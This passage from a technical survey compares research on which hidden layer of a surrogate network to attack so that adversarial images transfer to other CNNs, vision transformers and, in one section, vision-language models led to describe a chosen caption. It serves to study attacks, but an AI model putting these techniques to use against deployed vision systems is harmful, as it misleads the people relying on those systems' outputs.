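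The result for ImageNet targets is harder to reconcile with the other sweeps. Untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 weakened well before the end of the network, but here the last stage of ResNet-152 did well. One possibility is that the average for ImageNet networks includes the surrogate itself, where deep layers have an advantage. Another is that a generator trained on over a million images can't exploit the quirks of any single image, so it might overfit less when attacking a deep layer. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test either explanation.

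The main experiments used the end of the second stage in ResNet-152 against all three groups, although this compromise layer is the best choice for only one of them. The basic version of the attack still reduced average accuracy from 85% to 65% on the coarse-grained targets and from 91% to 47% on the fine-grained ones.

### Recent results on other tasks

Two ablations from 2025 show the same pattern outside ordinary image classification. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) includes nine transfer curves for face recognition networks, in which attacks near the middle layer generally transferred best. In *FSPGD* (2025), which attacks networks that label every pixel of an image, the middle layers of the encoder (the part that extracts features) transferred best.

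These results are some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to ImageNet labels. But the papers above use "middle" for layers anywhere from 10% to 92% of the way through a network, so without block names, the results may agree less closely than they seem to.

Not all recent results agree. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that middle layers were the worst choice and the last layer the best, but it attacked a vision transformer and measured the damage to classifiers built on that same transformer's last layer.

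### Comparing the sweeps

The table lists the sweeps for which the best layer can be matched to a specific block. The networks were trained on ImageNet unless the table gives another dataset. Relative depth again counts layers with trainable weights. Most papers report their results only as plots, so the last column describes the margin in words where there are no numbers.

| Sweep | Surrogate | Objective | Targeted | Best layer | Relative depth | Margin over the next layers |
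|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | DenseNet-121 (CIFAR-10) | Distance to one image | Yes | End of dense block 4 | 99% | Small: all of block 4 is strong |
| | VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | Same | Yes | First convolution of group 4 | 53% | Other middle layers also strong |
| | DenseNet-121 | Same | Yes | End of dense block 2 | 31% | Other early and middle layers also strong |
| *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* | DenseNet-121 | Class probe | Yes | End of dense block 3 | 72% | Layer at 65% also strong |
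| | ResNet-50 | Same | Yes | Stage 3, block 5 | 74% | Plot only |
| | VGG-19 | Same | Yes | Second convolution of group 5 | 74% | At most 2.3 points |
| Gao and colleagues, random labels | DenseNet-121 | Matching statistics | Yes | Dense block 4, layer 14 | 96% | Probably about a point |
| | ResNet-50 | Same | Yes | Stage 3, block 5 | 74% | Plot only |
| | VGG-19 | Same | Yes | First convolution of group 5 | 68% | At most 1 point |
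| | Inception-v3 | Same | Yes | Mixed_6c | 56% | At most 1 point |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Weighted features | No | Conv4a and Mixed_5b | 10%, 17% | The two are close |
| *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* | Inception-v3 | Weighted features | No | Conv4a to Mixed_6a | 10% to 35% | Small until after Mixed_6a |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, coarse-grained targets | ResNet-152 | Cosine similarity, generator | No | End of stage 1 | 7% | Plot only |
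| Same, fine-grained targets | ResNet-152 | Same | No | End of stage 2 | 22% | Plot only |
| Same, ImageNet targets | ResNet-152 | Same | No | End of stage 4 | 99% | Plot only |

The best layers range over almost the whole length of the network, which is too wide for claim (c) to be true of feature-level attacks in general. A weaker version, that one relative depth suits many networks if the attacker keeps the objective and the training data fixed, fits the results better. It holds for the three networks in the 2020 sweep and for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 in Gao and colleagues' sweep, but not for the other two networks in that sweep, which peaked at 56% and 96% depth.

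The target's training data has the clearest effect on the best layer, because Zhang, Li and colleagues changed it while keeping the surrogate and the objective the same. The effect of the objective is less certain, because the biggest differences appear between papers that also differ in steps, images, layers and definitions of success. Within a single paper, researchers usually compared several objectives and named one best layer for all of them, which suggests that small changes to the objective don't move the peak much. Replacing a single target image with a class probe, or a targeted attack with an untargeted one, is a larger change.

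### How flat the peaks are

Most of the peaks look broad. In the CIFAR-10 sweep of DenseNet-121, the best results came from layers 16 to 21, 76% to 99% of the way through the network. In the 2020 sweep, the best layer was at 72%, but one at 65% was also strong. On Inception-v3, untargeted attacks worked well at layers spanning about a quarter of the network.

The supplement to the 2019 paper contains the only direct numerical comparison of neighbouring layers, an experiment on images of house numbers. Inkawhich and colleagues used MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, as the surrogate and tested two adjacent layers against ResNet-50. With either layer, ResNet-50 mislabelled 83.76% of images. It gave the attacker's chosen label on 72.66% with one layer and 72.62% with the other. The team picked these two layers because they had looked alike in an earlier analysis and did not sweep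 the rest of the network, so other neighbouring layers may differ by more.

Some of the peaks are too low to locate precisely. When Gao and colleagues transferred their strongest attack from VGG-19 to Inception-v3, it produced the chosen random label for 0.28% of images, or 14 out of 5,000. An attack on another layer that succeeded on 10 images would look almost 30% worse, but chance could easily cause that difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that random labels make the results fluctuate, so they ran the main sweep with labels of a fixed difficulty.

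Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also makes it look better than it is. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly there by luck, so its advantage over neighbouring layers should shrink on new images. The 1,000-class check in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* partly guards against this, since success at the chosen layers stayed about as high when the classes changed.

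The choice of layer still matters. On Inception-v3, attack success dropped sharply at layers past Mix6a, and on CIFAR-10, attacking a good layer in DenseNet-121 produced the chosen label almost twice as often as attacking the class scores. Missing the best layer by a block or so makes little difference, but attacking the wrong part of the network can remove most of the benefit. The sweeps are therefore more useful for finding a good region for a given surrogate and objective than for finding a single best layer.

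## Layer sweeps on vision transformers

All the sweeps so far used convolutional surrogates. In ResNet-50, the output shrinks from 802,816 values after the first stage to 100,352 after the last, whereas every block of ViT-B/16 outputs 151,296. A sweep on ViT-B/16 therefore changes only depth, while one on ResNet-50 also changes resolution and width. This means map size can't help in choosing a ViT-B/16 block, although it was as good a guide as relative depth in the 2020 sweep.

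Swin and PiT do have stages, and Visformer is a hybrid, with convolutions in its first stage and attention in the other two.

The attacker also has to choose what to perturb inside a block. The attention step of block l turns each incoming token t into three vectors:

$$q = W_q\,t, \qquad k = W_k\,t, \qquad v = W_v\,t$$

The W matrices are learned weights. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the mixture. An attack can use the queries, keys, values or the block's output tokens as f_l(x).

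### Transfer between the two families

Two studies tested the momentum attack on the class scores in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested four networks of each family against one another. The surrogates in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) were VGG-19, the small convolutional network MNASNet and three sizes of DeiT, a plain vision transformer with a training recipe that works on ImageNet alone. The table shows averages of both studies' published rates, leaving out attacks on the surrogate itself.

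| Surrogate | Target | Wang, Yao and colleagues | Naseer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Convolutional | 79% | 50% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 32% | 33% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 57% | 46% |
| Transformer | Transformer | 46% | 70% |

In both studies, images altered on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found the same asymmetry with two attacks that query a model without using its gradients, so the cause is probably not something peculiar to transformer gradients. The paper suggests that these perturbations mostly change local details, to which transformers are less sensitive.

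Part of the asymmetry may come from the targets. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' data, the convolutional networks were easier to fool with surrogates of either family. Naseer and colleagues' data don't show this, but some of their transformer targets were closely related to the surrogates. ViT-S, for example, has the same architecture as DeiT-S, and attacks made on DeiT-S fooled it on 94% of images.

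Wang, Yao and colleagues found that Visformer-S was the best surrogate of their eight networks and ViT-B/16 the worst. Attacks computed on these two networks and tested on the others averaged 64% and 36%, respectively. They cite these averages when calling Visformer-S the most vulnerable network and ViT-B/16 the most robust, but the averages don't measure how easily either network is fooled. As a target, Visformer-S was harder to fool than any of the convolutional networks.

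Larger transformers also tend to be worse surrogates. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* attributes this to the extra attention blocks. But Naseer and colleagues found that transfer to ResNet-152 and a large ViT fell as the DeiT surrogate got larger. All three DeiTs have twelve blocks, so the number of blocks can't be the only reason.

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) takes transfer between the families as a sign that their features are more similar than one might expect. This reasoning assumes claim (b), that shared features cause transfer, so it can't also be evidence for that claim.

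Targeted transfer to transformers is much weaker. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which attacks many regions of the image at once, raised the average rate of producing a randomly chosen label from 0.6% to 1.0% in one comparison and from 2.8% to 7.7% in another. With rates this low, distinguishing neighbouring layers in a sweep would require a very large set of images.

### Adding noise to one layer

Wang, Yao and colleagues also ran the only sweep here that applies one method to both convolutional networks and transformers. At each step, their attack adds random noise to the output of one layer and follows the gradient of the ordinary classification loss. The noise changes the surrogate's behavior slightly each time, which should stop the perturbation from exploiting its quirks. The table shows the best layer for each network and the attack's average success against the other seven. Relative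 depth counts layers with trainable weights in the convolutional networks and blocks in the transformers.

| Surrogate | Best layer for the noise | Relative depth | Success without noise | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | First convolution | 2% | 55.6% | 61.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | First convolution | 2% | 51.8% | 59.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | First layer | 1% | 57.7% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | First layer | 5% | 44.1% | 55.4% |
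| Swin-B | First block of the first stage | 3% | 43.3% | 54.2% |
| PiT-B | First block of the second stage | 31% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Block 5 | 42% or 50% | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Visformer-S | First block of the third stage | 80% | 63.8% | 71.1% |

The depth given for PiT is correct only if its stages are numbered from zero, as Swin's are. Block 5 of ViT-B/16 is either the fifth or the sixth of its twelve blocks, depending on whether numbering starts at one or zero.

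The best layer is consistent across the convolutional networks but not across the transformers. The first-layer result doesn't contradict the deeper peaks in the earlier sweeps, because this attack never tries to move f_l(x) away from its original value. It always optimizes the class scores, and the choice of layer only determines where the noise enters. The best layer is therefore one where noise varies the gradient without ruining the network's predictions. This makes the middle layers of convolutional networks less suitable, since noise did the most damage there. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that noise in a shallow layer works like random changes to the input image, which other attacks already use to improve transfer.

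Adding noise at the wrong layer made the attack less successful than adding none. In ResNet-50, success fell from 61.9% with noise in the first convolution to 46.6% with noise after the pooling step that follows it. Success then rose and fell again over the later layers. In Visformer-S, the worst layer gave 37.0% and the best 74.2%, the widest range the study reports.

These gaps might partly reflect the noise level. Wang, Yao and colleagues tuned the noise strength at their chosen layer and kept it fixed for the eight-network sweep, which gives that layer an advantage. Activations can differ in scale between layers, so noise that is mild in one layer could be too strong in another.

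The ViT-B/16 result is weak evidence for a peak in the middle layers, although the curve appears to have one. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe the curve as stable across layers, and the noise raised the attack's success rate by less than three percentage points. They also report both 47.9% and 52.7% for what appears to be the same layer and noise strength, a difference larger than the gain from the noise.

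### Class information by depth

Naseer and colleagues measured how well a DeiT can classify images after each block. They passed the class token from every block to the network's final classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost zero for the first six blocks and rose towards the end.

This fits Raghu and colleagues' observation that the class token changes little in the first half of a vision transformer. An attacker who perturbed only the class token at a middle block might therefore be changing a vector that contains little information about the image.

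The early blocks may contain useful information despite their low accuracy. The final classifier was trained only on the last block's class token, so earlier tokens may hold the information in a form it can't use. Naseer and colleagues tested this by adding a small module after each block and training only these modules, for one pass through the ImageNet training set. Each module passes the class token through a linear layer and the patch tokens through a convolutional block, then adds the results. Accuracy improved greatly, especially in the earlier blocks.

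Some of this improvement may come from the added module, as with the connectors in model stitching. A convolutional block can compute new features from the patch tokens, so it is a less strict test of the original features than a 1×1 connector.

Their attack uses the predictions from all the blocks at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{k=1}^{12} \mathcal{L}\big(g(c_k(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

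where c_k is the class token after block k, g is the final classifier, y is the correct label and 𝓛 is the classification loss. In the stronger version, the trained modules process the tokens before they reach g. The table shows how often the momentum attack fooled ResNet-152.

| Surrogate | Parameters | Last block only | All blocks | All blocks with trained modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 5 million | 45.6% | 45.6% | 54.0% |
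| DeiT-S | 22 million | 45.1% | 49.5% | 61.7% |
| DeiT-B | 86 million | 44.7% | 54.3% | 70.2% |

Including the hidden blocks of the large DeiT in the objective clearly helps an attack, which is good evidence against relying on the last block alone. But Naseer and colleagues always sum over every block rather than sweeping layers, so their results don't show whether the gain came from the middle of the network or from the last few blocks.

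They also measured how often the altered images fooled the classifiers at each block of the surrogate itself. The ordinary momentum attack failed on the early blocks, while their version worked about as well on the intermediate blocks as on the last.

### A feature-level sweep

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest sweep of a feature-level attack on a transformer. It uses two ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet without labels, DINO, which learned to give matching outputs for different views of an image, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches. For each model, Wu and colleagues trained a generator to minimize the cosine similarity between the hidden features of the original and altered images, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. They gave more weight to the patches that the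 class token attends to.

Wu and colleagues attacked layers 1 to 11 in turn. With both surrogates, transfer tended to rise with depth and then dropped at layer 11, the last one. Layer 10 did best. If the numbering starts at zero, it is the eleventh of twelve blocks, or 92% of the way through. They suggest that deeper layers hold richer and more general information, except for the last, which is too specialised to the network's training task.

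The next table averages their results over six convolutional and five transformer targets. It also includes two older generator attacks for comparison. The Beyond ImageNet Attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues targets a hidden layer, and CDA uses the class scores.

| Surrogate | Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Beyond ImageNet Attack | 80% | 25% |
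| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | Beyond ImageNet Attack | 34% | 13% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | CDA | 85% | 64% |
| DINO | Layer 10 | 79% | 46% |
| MAE | Layer 10 | 83% | 48% |
| DINO and MAE together | Layer 10 of each | 92% | 64% |

The Beyond ImageNet Attack did much worse when its surrogate was an ordinary ViT-B/16 instead of ResNet-152. Wu and colleagues don't say which ViT layer it attacked, so a poor choice of layer could explain some of the drop. CDA did very well with the same ViT, so the surrogate wasn't the problem. Wu and colleagues argue that training with labels limits how useful a transformer's features are to an attacker. In their ablation, their method worked better with DINO or MAE than with the ordinary ViT against every target, but they did not repeat the layer sweep on the ordinary ViT.

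A late peak counts against claim (b). Raghu and colleagues found that the final third of a vision transformer's layers resembled no layer of a ResNet. Wu and colleagues' best layer is in that third, yet their attack fooled most of the convolutional networks. Raghu and colleagues measured supervised models trained mostly on a much larger dataset, so DINO and MAE might resemble ResNets more closely at that depth. But on the available evidence, similarity to the target's layers doesn't predict the best layer.

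Attacks on the late layer also transferred well to some networks trained on other data. Against a bird species classifier based on the convolutional network SENet154, the combined DINO and MAE attack succeeded on 79.6% of images, compared with 68.2% for the best version of the Beyond ImageNet Attack. Attacks on the late layers of supervised convolutional surrogates transferred poorly to other datasets. DINO and MAE may differ because they never learned ImageNet's labels, so their late layers are less specialised for those labels. However, the Beyond ImageNet Attack did better against ResNet-50 classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. Wu and colleagues did not run a layer sweep on any of these targets.

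### Queries, keys, values and tokens

Wu and colleagues compared the four possible targets inside a block, all at layer 10, with MAE and DINO as surrogates. Attacking the output tokens, the usual practice in feature-level attacks, transferred worst with both. Queries worked best with MAE and keys with DINO, although the differences between targets were smaller with DINO.

The comparison puts the output tokens at a slight disadvantage. Layer 10 computes its queries and keys from the output tokens of layer 9, but its own output tokens have also passed through its attention step and small network. Layer 11 computes its queries and keys from these output tokens, and the attack weakened at layer 11. Some of the tokens' weaker performance may therefore come from depth. Attacking the output tokens of layer 9 would be a fairer comparison.

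Wu and colleagues explain DINO's preference for keys by saying that one copy of the network produces a query and a second copy, the teacher, produces a key. This seems to confuse two meanings of the words. In some methods for learning without labels, "query" and "key" refer to two views of the same image, not the vectors used in attention. A more plausible reason is their observation that queries and keys look less noisy than values and tokens when visualised, but it rests on a few pictures.

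The choice of component also matters in the backward pass, even when the objective is the class scores. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* found that transfer improved when the attack ignored the gradients that pass through the attention weights. The gradient calculation then accounts for changes in the values that each block mixes but treats the mixing proportions as fixed. The paper's explanation is that the ignored gradients make the perturbation overfit to the surrogate.

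*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) removes the most extreme token gradients as they pass back through each component. On ViT-B/16, applying this to the attention component improved transfer more than applying it to any other component. Transfer improved when the attack removed one extreme token gradient and fell when it removed more than three.

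Both sets of results indicate that a transformer surrogate needs special treatment at the attention step, but they don't show at what depth, because both methods modify gradients throughout the network. The results are also consistent with Wu and colleagues' success in attacking queries and keys, since an attacker can choose keys as the objective and still change how the gradient travels from there to the pixels.

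### Vision-language encoders

Vision-language models answer questions about images by passing the output of an image encoder to a language model. The encoder is often a vision transformer from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a vision-language model would describe something else, such as a bathroom instead of wolves. They used a CLIP image encoder as the surrogate and ran the attack for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255.

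The attack pulls the representation of the altered image towards the chosen caption and towards several reference images that fit the caption. At three hidden layers, it compares the altered image's class token and the average of its patch tokens with those of the reference images. It also compares the class token at those layers with the caption's hidden representation.

| Image encoder | Blocks attacked | Relative depth |
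|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 7, 9, 11 of 12 | 58%, 75%, 92% |
| ViT-L | 14, 18, 22 of 24 | 58%, 75%, 92% |
| ViT-G | 23, 30, 37 of 40 | 58%, 75%, 93% |

Wang, Luo and colleagues compared several sets of layers to attack on UniDiffuser, a small model with a ViT-B encoder. Attacking several layers at once worked better than attacking any one of them, and three layers worked best. Layers spread over the second half of the encoder worked better than the deepest consecutive layers. The same spacing also worked better than the alternatives they tried on BLIP-2 and LLaVA, which have larger encoders.

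This is the best support for claim (c) among the transformer results, because the same relative depths worked for three sizes of encoder. But all three are plain vision transformers trained to match images with text, so the result provides no evidence about Swin or PiT. The surrogate also seems to be the same size as the encoder inside each target, and for UniDiffuser both may be the same CLIP model. If so, the attacker would have part of the target, and the best layers might differ for an unrelated encoder.

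Ablating the objective's terms shows how much the hidden layers add. GPT-4 judged whether each model's description matched the chosen caption.

| Target | Caption only, last layer | Caption plus reference images, last layer | Caption plus reference images, three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2% | 83.2% | 84.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6% | 83.3% | 92.3% |
| LLaVA | 27.6% | 66.1% | 92.9% |

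The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since the reference images alone account for much of the improvement. Using those images at hidden layers instead of the last layer added 27 points on LLaVA, 9 on BLIP-2 and less than 2 on UniDiffuser. All these attacks used three layers at once, so it isn't possible to tell from these results which of the three mattered most.

### The position of the peak

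None of these studies found a middle peak in a transformer as clear as those in convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50's peak 74% of the way through in two targeted sweeps. The feature-level results on plain transformers point to a later and broader best region. Wu and colleagues' curves kept rising until about 92% of the way through, and Wang, Luo and colleagues did best with layers spread from 58% to 92%. The 2025 attack on vision foundation models did best at the last layer, but this is weaker evidence because its targets were built on the surrogate.

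Visformer has the sharpest peak among the transformers, at 80%, but this result comes from the noise experiment, and Visformer is partly convolutional. The results also differ in training, budget and whether the attack was targeted, and most of the layer curves appear only as plots.

An attacker moving from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 could choose a layer by relative depth or by CKA. Keeping the same relative depth, 74%, gives about the ninth of twelve blocks, which is within the range that Wang, Luo and colleagues found useful. Matching layers by CKA gives around the fifth block, according to Raghu and colleagues' comparison. Wu and colleagues' curves were still rising at that block, so relative depth, though cruder, would probably be the better guide for a feature-level attack.

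## Why the transfer curve rises and then falls

In most sweeps on convolutional networks, attacks transfer better as the attacked layer gets deeper, up to some point, and worse after it. Shared features alone can't explain the rise, so something else must limit attacks on early layers. Yosinski and colleagues found the most general features in the first two layers, and Klause and Bunzel found the highest CKA near the input. If transfer depended only on sharing, the first layer would be the best one to attack.

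Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) combined the ideas of shared features and damping in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, an earlier version of the paper by Huang and colleagues. They hypothesised that the features of different networks are similar up to a certain layer and then diverge, and that an attacker should disturb the last layer before the divergence. They preferred a late layer because they regarded the disturbance as roughly random noise, which each further layer weakens.

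They did not compare the hidden layers of different networks, so they didn't test the divergence. The closest they came was attacking each of the 256 feature maps in ResNet-18's third stage separately, with GoogLeNet (the first Inception network) as the target. Attacks transferred better on maps whose activations varied more across the dataset, which they took as a sign that these maps carry information the networks share. That is plausible, since Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained networks mostly share their high-variance directions. But attacks on high-variance maps may also transfer better because those maps have more effect on the output.

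### The inflection-point hypothesis

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich and three co-authors propose that the targeted transfer curve peaks where a network's features change from task-specific to model-specific. On this account, early layers build task-specific features, which the data and the task require and any good network has to build in some form. Later layers adapt those features to one network's own way of producing class scores. Layers before the peak don't represent the classes well enough for an attacker to aim at one, and attacks on layers after it exploit peculiarities of the surrogate.

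To support this, the team measured how far an attack moves each layer towards the chosen class:

$$\text{disruption}_l = p(y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - p(y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x))$$

The probabilities come from the probes the team had trained for the attack. A disruption of 0.8 at layer l means the altered image raised the probe's probability for the chosen class by 80 percentage points. The team measured this at every probed layer of the surrogate and both targets.

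Attacks on early layers disrupted early layers the most, and the effect faded with depth. Attacks on the last layers, or on the class scores, disrupted the surrogate's last layers the most but often failed to disrupt the target's. Attacks on the layers that transferred best strongly disrupted layers throughout the networks. The largest disruption in any target layer was about 80 points with DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate and about 40 with VGG-19.

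Much of this restates the transfer results. At the target's last layers, a high probability for the chosen class is almost the same as a successful targeted attack, so the best attacks were bound to score well there. At the attacked layer of the surrogate, the attack directly maximises the probability that disruption measures. The layers in between are more informative. A late attack can fool the end of the surrogate without making the surrogate's middle layers respond as they would to the chosen class, which fits the idea that late attacks use shortcuts that other networks lack. But disruption doesn't show whether a layer's features are task-specific or model-specific. Testing that would require an independent comparison, such as stitching, to see whether the surrogate's and target's features diverge at the layer where transfer peaks.

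The team's other measure comes closer to a test because it doesn't involve an attack. For 500 images, they compared the scores of the ten class probes at each layer with the surrogate's scores for those classes. They converted both sets to probabilities and measured the difference between them with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The probes in early layers agreed little with the surrogate's output. In all three networks, agreement began to climb sharply at the layer that transferred best, and the team concluded that later layers overfit the architecture.

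The probes' agreement with the surrogate could also rise with depth because the probes become more accurate. Deeper layers separate the classes better, so their probes should agree more with any accurate network, including the targets. If the features become model-specific, agreement with the surrogate should grow faster than agreement with the targets, but the team compared the probes only with the surrogate.

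They also measured how many small attack steps it takes to push an image into a region where a probe is confident of another class, compared with a region where it is confident of the image's own class. By this measure, the classes were furthest apart in DenseNet-121, the best surrogate, and much less separated in VGG-19, the worst. This could explain the height of the curves, though not where they peak.

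### Direction and linearity

Huang and colleagues replaced the 2018 hypothesis with an account based on three factors. Their attack enlarges the disturbance that an existing adversarial image causes at layer l, using the direction of that disturbance as a guide. They argue that attacking a deeper layer improves transfer because the guide gets better and the rest of the network becomes easier to approximate with a linear function. In the last few layers, however, the surrogate becomes too linear and transfer falls.

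**The guide.** They compare the guide with the perturbation that fools the most networks in a large set M:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{m \in M} \mathbb{I}[m(x') \neq m(x)]$$

The direction from x to x* is the "best transfer direction". Huang and colleagues estimated it by computing a perturbation that fools all four of their CIFAR-10 networks: ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and SENet-18 (a residual network that also learns to reweight its feature maps). At each layer of the surrogate, they then measured the angle between the change this perturbation causes and the change an ordinary one causes. The angle shrank with depth, though they report the angles only as a plot.

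Some shrinkage would occur anyway. The four networks include the surrogate, so both perturbations push the surrogate away from the correct label. Near the output, where the representation is reduced to ten class scores, two changes that lower the correct class's score are likely to point in similar directions.

The best evidence in these papers on why the curve rises comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues guided their attack with the multi-network perturbation instead of the ordinary one. Transfer improved substantially in the early layers and hardly at all in the late ones. The surrogate and its layers were the same in both cases, so the early layers must be able to support a transferable attack when the attacker knows which direction to perturb the features in. However, the new guide came from the target networks themselves, which a real attacker couldn't use.

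The direction of the disturbance also matters within a single layer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* reports that attacks of this kind often drift away from their guide as they enlarge the disturbance, which greatly reduces their success. The paper's method keeps the disturbance large and aligned with the guide, and it transferred better to convolutional networks and vision transformers.

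**Linearity.** The objective in Huang and colleagues' attack is a dot product with a fixed direction, so every point on a plane perpendicular to the guide scores the same. In effect, the attack approximates the surrogate's decision boundary with a flat plane. The approximation improves with depth because fewer nonlinear steps remain between the layer and the output. At the last hidden layer it can be exact, since class a beats class b whenever

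$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot f_l(x) + c_a - c_b > 0$$

where w and c are the weights and constants of the final layer.

But the attacker has to cross the target's boundary. Huang and colleagues define a "true" boundary by the majority vote of many networks. It should usually be flatter than any one network's boundary, because voting averages out individual quirks. At the last layer, however, the surrogate's boundary is exactly flat and the true boundary probably isn't. They suggest that this reversal causes transfer to fall.

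They tested this on two variants of ResNet-18, each with three extra linear layers before the final one. One variant had a nonlinear activation after each added layer. The other had none, so its three added layers were equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Transfer fell less steeply towards the end of the variant with activations, as they had predicted, but it was also worse in earlier layers. The experiment gives the explanation some support, though adding activations also changes what the layers can compute and therefore what they learn in training.

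### Evidence that linear surrogates transfer better

In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested how linearity affects ordinary attacks, which target the class scores. They removed all the activations (ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero) from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested a briefly retrained version of this network and LinBP, a method that leaves the original network intact and ignores those ReLUs only when computing the gradient. The table gives the average success against three other convolutional networks, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255).

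| Surrogate | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 41% | 64% |
| ReLUs removed | 29% | 76% |
| ReLUs removed, then retrained for the best number of epochs | 56% | 91% |
| LinBP | 57% | 91% |

Removing the ReLUs without retraining hurt the one-step attack, probably because it also reduced the network's accuracy. In the other cases, attacks transferred better from a surrogate with a more linear second half. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity near the output causes the curve to fall.

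The two results may be compatible, because they concern different parts of the network. Without its ReLUs, the upper half of VGG-19 is close to a weighted sum of the third block's outputs, so an attack on the class scores works much like a feature-level attack at the end of that block, just under halfway through the network. Inkawhich and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 layer in VGG-19 was the next convolution. Guo and colleagues also note that feature-level attacks have more linear objectives because they skip the later layers and the final loss, and suggest that this might account for part of the attacks' success.

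Another explanation for the fall is that the gradient from a deeper layer has to pass through more of the surrogate's nonlinear steps to reach the pixels. Each ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, and the pattern of blocked values is specific to the surrogate. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) similarly argues that ReLU and max-pooling weaken the link between the gradient and the loss.

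Its results also show a limit to the benefit of linearity. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an ordinary iterative attack fooled DenseNet on 36.9% of images. LinBP raised this to 59.3%, and a method that changes the ReLU gradients less drastically reached 62.8%. The milder method also did better against the other eight targets, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Guo and colleagues found that the starting point matters too, so LinBP requires a choice of depth even though it has no feature-level objective. They ignored ReLUs in only about the last half of VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and they warn that removing more of them makes a surrogate less accurate and its gradients less like the target's.

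### Weak shallow layers and overfitted deep layers

Attack papers often give a shorter explanation. After their Inception-v3 sweep, Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggested that shallow features have less influence on the output, while attacks on deep layers overfit the surrogate. They did not test either claim separately, but other studies provide some evidence.

The evidence on shallow layers is mixed. The 2020 sweep left out VGG-19's first eight convolutions because disturbing them had very little effect on classification, but in the same study, attacks from the earliest layers tested caused many untargeted mistakes. The team inferred that later layers amplify an early disturbance without steering it towards a particular class, whereas Huang, Gu and colleagues assumed that later layers damp it.

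The most direct measurement of influence is an experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues, in which noise did the most damage in the middle layers of convolutional networks. This supports the claim about shallow layers, but it doesn't show that influence grows all the way to the output. In ResNet-50, shifting the average activation hurt accuracy more than adding zero-mean noise. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, because most random directions are harmless and an attacker looks for the harmful ones.

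The tables in Huang, Gu and colleagues are useful for the claim about deep layers because they show results on the surrogate and the targets side by side. The networks are the same four CIFAR-10 classifiers, which are about 95% accurate before the attack. In the table below, lower numbers mean a stronger attack, and the last column averages the three networks other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Attacked layer | Accuracy left on surrogate | Accuracy left on targets |
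|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | First convolution | 12.3% | 38.7% |
| | End of stage 1 | 15.4% | 45.8% |
| | End of stage 2 | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| | End of stage 3 | 7.4% | 30.3% |
| | End of stage 4 | 5.5% | 47.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | End of dense block 3 | 7.1% | 30.9% |
| | Transition after block 3 | 3.1% | 28.7% |
| | End of dense block 4 | 2.6% | 29.8% |
| | Batch normalisation after block 4 | 4.1% | 41.4% |
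| GoogLeNet | Second-to-last block | 1.3% | 33.1% |
| | Last block | 2.0% | 55.9% |

Moving from stage 3 to stage 4 of ResNet-18 made the attack stronger on the surrogate and much weaker on the targets. This is overfitting in the ordinary sense, so the claim about deep layers fits this case. In DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, the step that ruined transfer also slightly weakened the attack on the surrogate.

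The claim about shallow layers has weaker support. Attacking the first convolution of ResNet-18 transferred better than attacking stage 1 or stage 4, and better than the ordinary iterative attack, which left the target models with 49.6% accuracy. The first-convolution attack may have done well partly because it started from an image that was already adversarial.

Most of the explanations also don't easily account for one result in the DenseNet-121 rows. The accuracy left on the targets was almost 12 points higher when the attack used the layer after batch normalisation than when it used the layer before. When a trained network classifies images, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each feature map, so it adds no new features, and the same nonlinear steps remain above both layers. Rescaling does change which maps dominate the attack's objective, so the relative scale of the maps might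 matter as much as their content.

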